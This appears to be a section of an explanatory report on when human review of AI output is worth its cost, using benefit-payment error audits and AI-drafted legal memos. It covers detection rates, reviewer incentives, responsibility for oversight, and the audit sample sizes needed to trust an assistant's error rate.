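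AI flags alone were not always enough because some errors leave no trace in the file. AI could notice that a caseworker had typed the wrong wage from a payslip, but not that an applicant had a second job and never mentioned it. In the simulation, AI flags 80% of the visible errors and staff correct 80% of those they check, so the process removes at most 64% of visible errors and none of the others. To get below 6%, a state with a 10% error rate has to remove more than 40% of the wrongly paid money, which is possible only if over 62% of that money comes from visible errors. This kind of review was enough in California, but in Massachusetts the error rate was still above 6% after staff had checked every flag.

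Risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. Part of the combined approach's advantage comes from the study's assumptions that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. No AI system read a case file for the study. When Chohlas-Wood changed the assumption about which errors AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that succeeded with AI flags alone ranged from 14 to 27.

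Memos can contain the same kind of error. If the client forgot to mention that he had signed an agreement extending the time to sue, a reviewer could not discover this by comparing the AI memo with the file and would have to ask him.

### Owners and autonomy

Someone also has to be responsible for keeping to the limit. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people can oversee AI agents effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see enough of what it does, can control it, and can step in early enough. People who lack the authority or resources to do this risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. A partner who is responsible for an AI assistant's work therefore needs the power to stop using the assistant and the time to check its work.

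She also needs a reason to check, since most of the loss from an error she misses falls on others. The firm could reward her for checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, such rewards lead more workers to check AI output. But if the firm pays for time spent, she may spend longer on reviews without finding more errors.

Making each check cheaper may work better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort, or when what they stood to lose from an error was more obvious. If links to the quoted statutes cut the cost of a review from $50 to $15, the break-even loss for checking an AI memo would fall from $2,500 to $750. A partner who stands to lose only $1,000 from a missed error would then have a reason to check AI memos too.

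A firm can reduce checking one kind of task at a time as evidence accumulates, as teaching hospitals do with residents, but a good demonstration is not enough evidence. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and setup. Of these, 57 got everything right in a single run on one case, but only 32 met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and, where applicable, consistent answers, genuine citations and useful confidence ratings. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* completed 84% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three.

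According to Lijo, a firm can be 95% confident that an error rate is below a given limit if it audits enough drafts and finds no errors, where the number of drafts is about three divided by the limit. For a limit of 2%, the firm would have to audit 149 memos, which would cost $7,450 at $50 each. The rule is demanding, because an AI assistant that errs in only 1% of memos has a 22% chance of completing 149 without an error. A firm could instead audit more memos and allow a few errors.

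The audits also have to be more thorough than the partner's usual reviews. If the auditor catches only half of the errors, finding no errors in 149 memos shows only that the error rate is below about 4%, which the firm already believed about its AI assistant.
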